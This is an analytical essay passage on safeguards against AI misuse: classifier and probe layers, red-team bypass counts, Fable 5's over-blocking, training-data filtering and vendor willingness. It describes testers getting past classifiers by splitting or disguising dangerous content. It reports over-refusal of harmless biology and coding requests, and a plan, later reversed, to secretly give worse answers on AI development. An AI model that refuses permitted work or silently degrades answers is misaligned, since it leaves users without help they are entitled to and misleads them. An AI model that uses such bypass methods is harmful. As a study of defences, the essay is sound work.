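The scale for rating bypasses that Anthropic proposed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) has the same limitation. It scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that produced sexual fakes would score low on the first measure because many nudification sites already exist, but it would harm the person in the picture just as much.

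### Layers will still let something through

In hostile tests of OpenAI's image systems, combining filters caught more policy-violating images than any one filter, but some always got through. Anthropic's published work on text filters shows a similar pattern, with much lower failure rates.

Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past this pair by splitting up or disguising dangerous content. Anthropic's researchers replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. OpenAI made a similar change for pictures when it began judging instructions and uploaded photographs together.

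The newest version adds a probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose, for illustration, that the system blocks anything with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the larger classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the user gets the answer. Because the larger classifier can override the probe's false alarms in this way, the probe can be set to flag exchanges quite often.

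Anthropic asked testers to find ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious bypass is one that worked for more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious bypasses found | Test queries | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
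|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate of serious bypasses fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. Even if the two systems were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of the last having at most one of their 14 combined bypasses. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness.

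The layers seem to complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Layers help most when they miss different things, and a probe inside the model has access to different information from a classifier outside it.

One could argue that the few remaining failures don't matter. The one serious bypass of the newest system took 30 hours to find, and nobody found one that worked for all eight questions. Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse, so a person might succeed and still receive instructions that don't work. On a set of hard science questions, two methods of disguise cut an earlier Claude model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

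But the two methods did very different amounts of damage, so attackers may find others that do less. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal bypasses of the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Before Fable 5's release, testers in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

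How much filter failure to tolerate became a practical question on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Amazon researchers had gotten the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. It said weaker models could do the same things, and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but it is sound if every filter has some narrow gaps, because demanding zero failures would then amount to banning the model.

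The prediction would look wrong if skilled, well-paid attackers spent a year on a widely used system without finding a serious bypass, and a review of stored conversations found none either. The review is necessary because an attacker who finds a bypass may not report it.

### Tightening will cost legitimate use

Anthropic openly chose to over-block with Fable 5. It gave the classifiers a much larger "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that they blocked, than in any earlier launch. For biology and chemistry, it went further and passed most requests to Opus 4.8. Google made a similar choice in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from drawing any people, but Fable 5's users at least got an answer from another model.

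Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for one group, as DALL·E 3's low overall refusal rate hid its refusals of political prompts about China. Someone who used Fable 5 only for biology would have triggered the filter constantly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even the question "What is protein?" switched a reporter to a weaker model, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards.

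The Amazon report led Anthropic to tighten the filter again. By 30 June it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the change also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. OpenAI's block on Mindgard's image prompt failed after small changes in wording, so a fair test of Anthropic's fix would include variations the developers had not seen.

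The wrongful blocks then fell. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic said some users of Fable 5.1 would see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce interventions, since a company founder told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

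A drop in the number of blocked requests doesn't show whether a filter has become more accurate or just looser. Suppose the old filter stopped 100 biology requests, of which 10 were dangerous, and the new one stops 15 of the same 100. Those 15 could include all 10 dangerous requests, or only one or two. Either way, blocks fall by 85%. To tell these cases apart, we would need to count the dangerous requests that each filter let through.

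Models can differ greatly in this kind of judgement. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological designs, recorded how often three Claude models refused to deal with toxin sequences and with harmless ones:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

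Opus 4.8 refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet 5. It also refused slightly fewer toxins, but that difference could be chance. If 1% of 10,000 sequences were toxins, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 3,720 harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 about 650. A model that refuses to assess a sequence has not determined whether it is dangerous, which is a problem if a laboratory wants to use that model as the filter.

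These results support the view that better filters can avoid the trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues' figures also support it, since the newest system had fewer bypasses and fewer refusals than the first. In an earlier test, the first *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rates are so low partly because these classifiers cover only a few weapons topics. Fable 5's filters covered hacking and most of biology, where dangerous and ordinary requests are much more alike, so the low refusal rates for weapons may not carry over.

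The prediction may also be impossible to disprove, because if refusals don't rise after a vendor tightens a filter, one can always say the filter got better at judging context. Hurried changes are a fairer test because they leave the vendor little time to improve the filter's judgement. If vendors repeatedly closed serious gaps within weeks without refusing more of a fixed set of harmless requests, that would count against the prediction. Anthropic's June fix is one case in its favour.

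Outsiders can run such a test only if they can see when a filter acts. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. A researcher affected by mistake would have got a poor answer with no explanation, much as a user of an image model with an erased concept might get a badly drawn bus. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

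### Filters depend on control of the weights

Users of Stable Diffusion could leave out its safety checker, and they can do the same with any separate classifier shipped with an open-weight language model. Training-data filtering is the safeguard most likely to be an exception, because it leaves a gap in what the model has learned, which users can't switch off.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained several from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some they removed documents related to dangerous biology. A blocklist first flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. In the strict version, the researchers discarded all of these. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last stage of training and approved nearly half, including a lot of ordinary science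 that the blocklist alone would have thrown out. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while users can typically undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The resistance to retraining is the best evidence against the prediction, because the protection held even when the researchers had full control of the weights.

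It has limits, however. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so someone with more text and computing power might succeed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, and none of the defences tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The models were also small and not trained to compete with the best of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

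Filtering the training data helped image models much less in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that an image model can combine ordinary things it has learned, such as bodies, blood and poses, into a picture it never saw. A laboratory method depends more on particular facts, which are harder to reconstruct from general knowledge. Data filtering may therefore protect better against some of the most serious risks than against the most common image abuse.

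The prediction would be wrong if a highly capable open-weight model, filtered in this way, remained unable to give dangerous help after well-funded experts retrained it and connected it to search tools. The evidence so far suggests that data filtering can make misuse of an open-weight model harder, but a determined user can still work around it.

Keeping the weights private isn't a complete safeguard either. Competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and release those models without the original filters. Anthropic has Fable 5 pass suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Someone could also steal the weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment.

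### Willingness will matter as much as technique

The Grok episode is the main evidence for this prediction, since rival companies' systems refused requests that Grok accepted. A willing vendor may also hold back a model because its filters aren't good enough.

Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, so in autumn 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches and was separate from the six-week training delay.

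Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including which safeguards they use and how they test them. He accepts that the risks can never reach zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small.

The pause is also the best argument against this prediction. Anthropic was willing to filter, but its technique wasn't good enough to stop attackers while letting biologists work, so the only safe choice was to withhold the models. One company's restraint also has a limited effect if others don't share it. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could soon offer similar abilities with weaker filters.

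Outsiders can't easily measure willingness, either. A vendor may describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, or stay cautious only because a government insists. Anthropic chose the original safety margin for Fable 5, but the June classifier came after a government order. Rules such as the EU's ban on nudification systems could make a vendor's willingness less important by setting a minimum that every company has to meet.

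A useful test would compare companies whose models have similar abilities but whose policies, safety staffing and release decisions differ. Testers would send each system the same hostile and harmless requests, and repeat the test after each major release. If the companies that invested less in safety and released sooner did not miss more harmful requests or wrongly refuse more harmless ones, the prediction that their filters perform worse would be wrong. The comparison would have to include requests that every company prohibits, because otherwise it would mostly measure differences in their rules.
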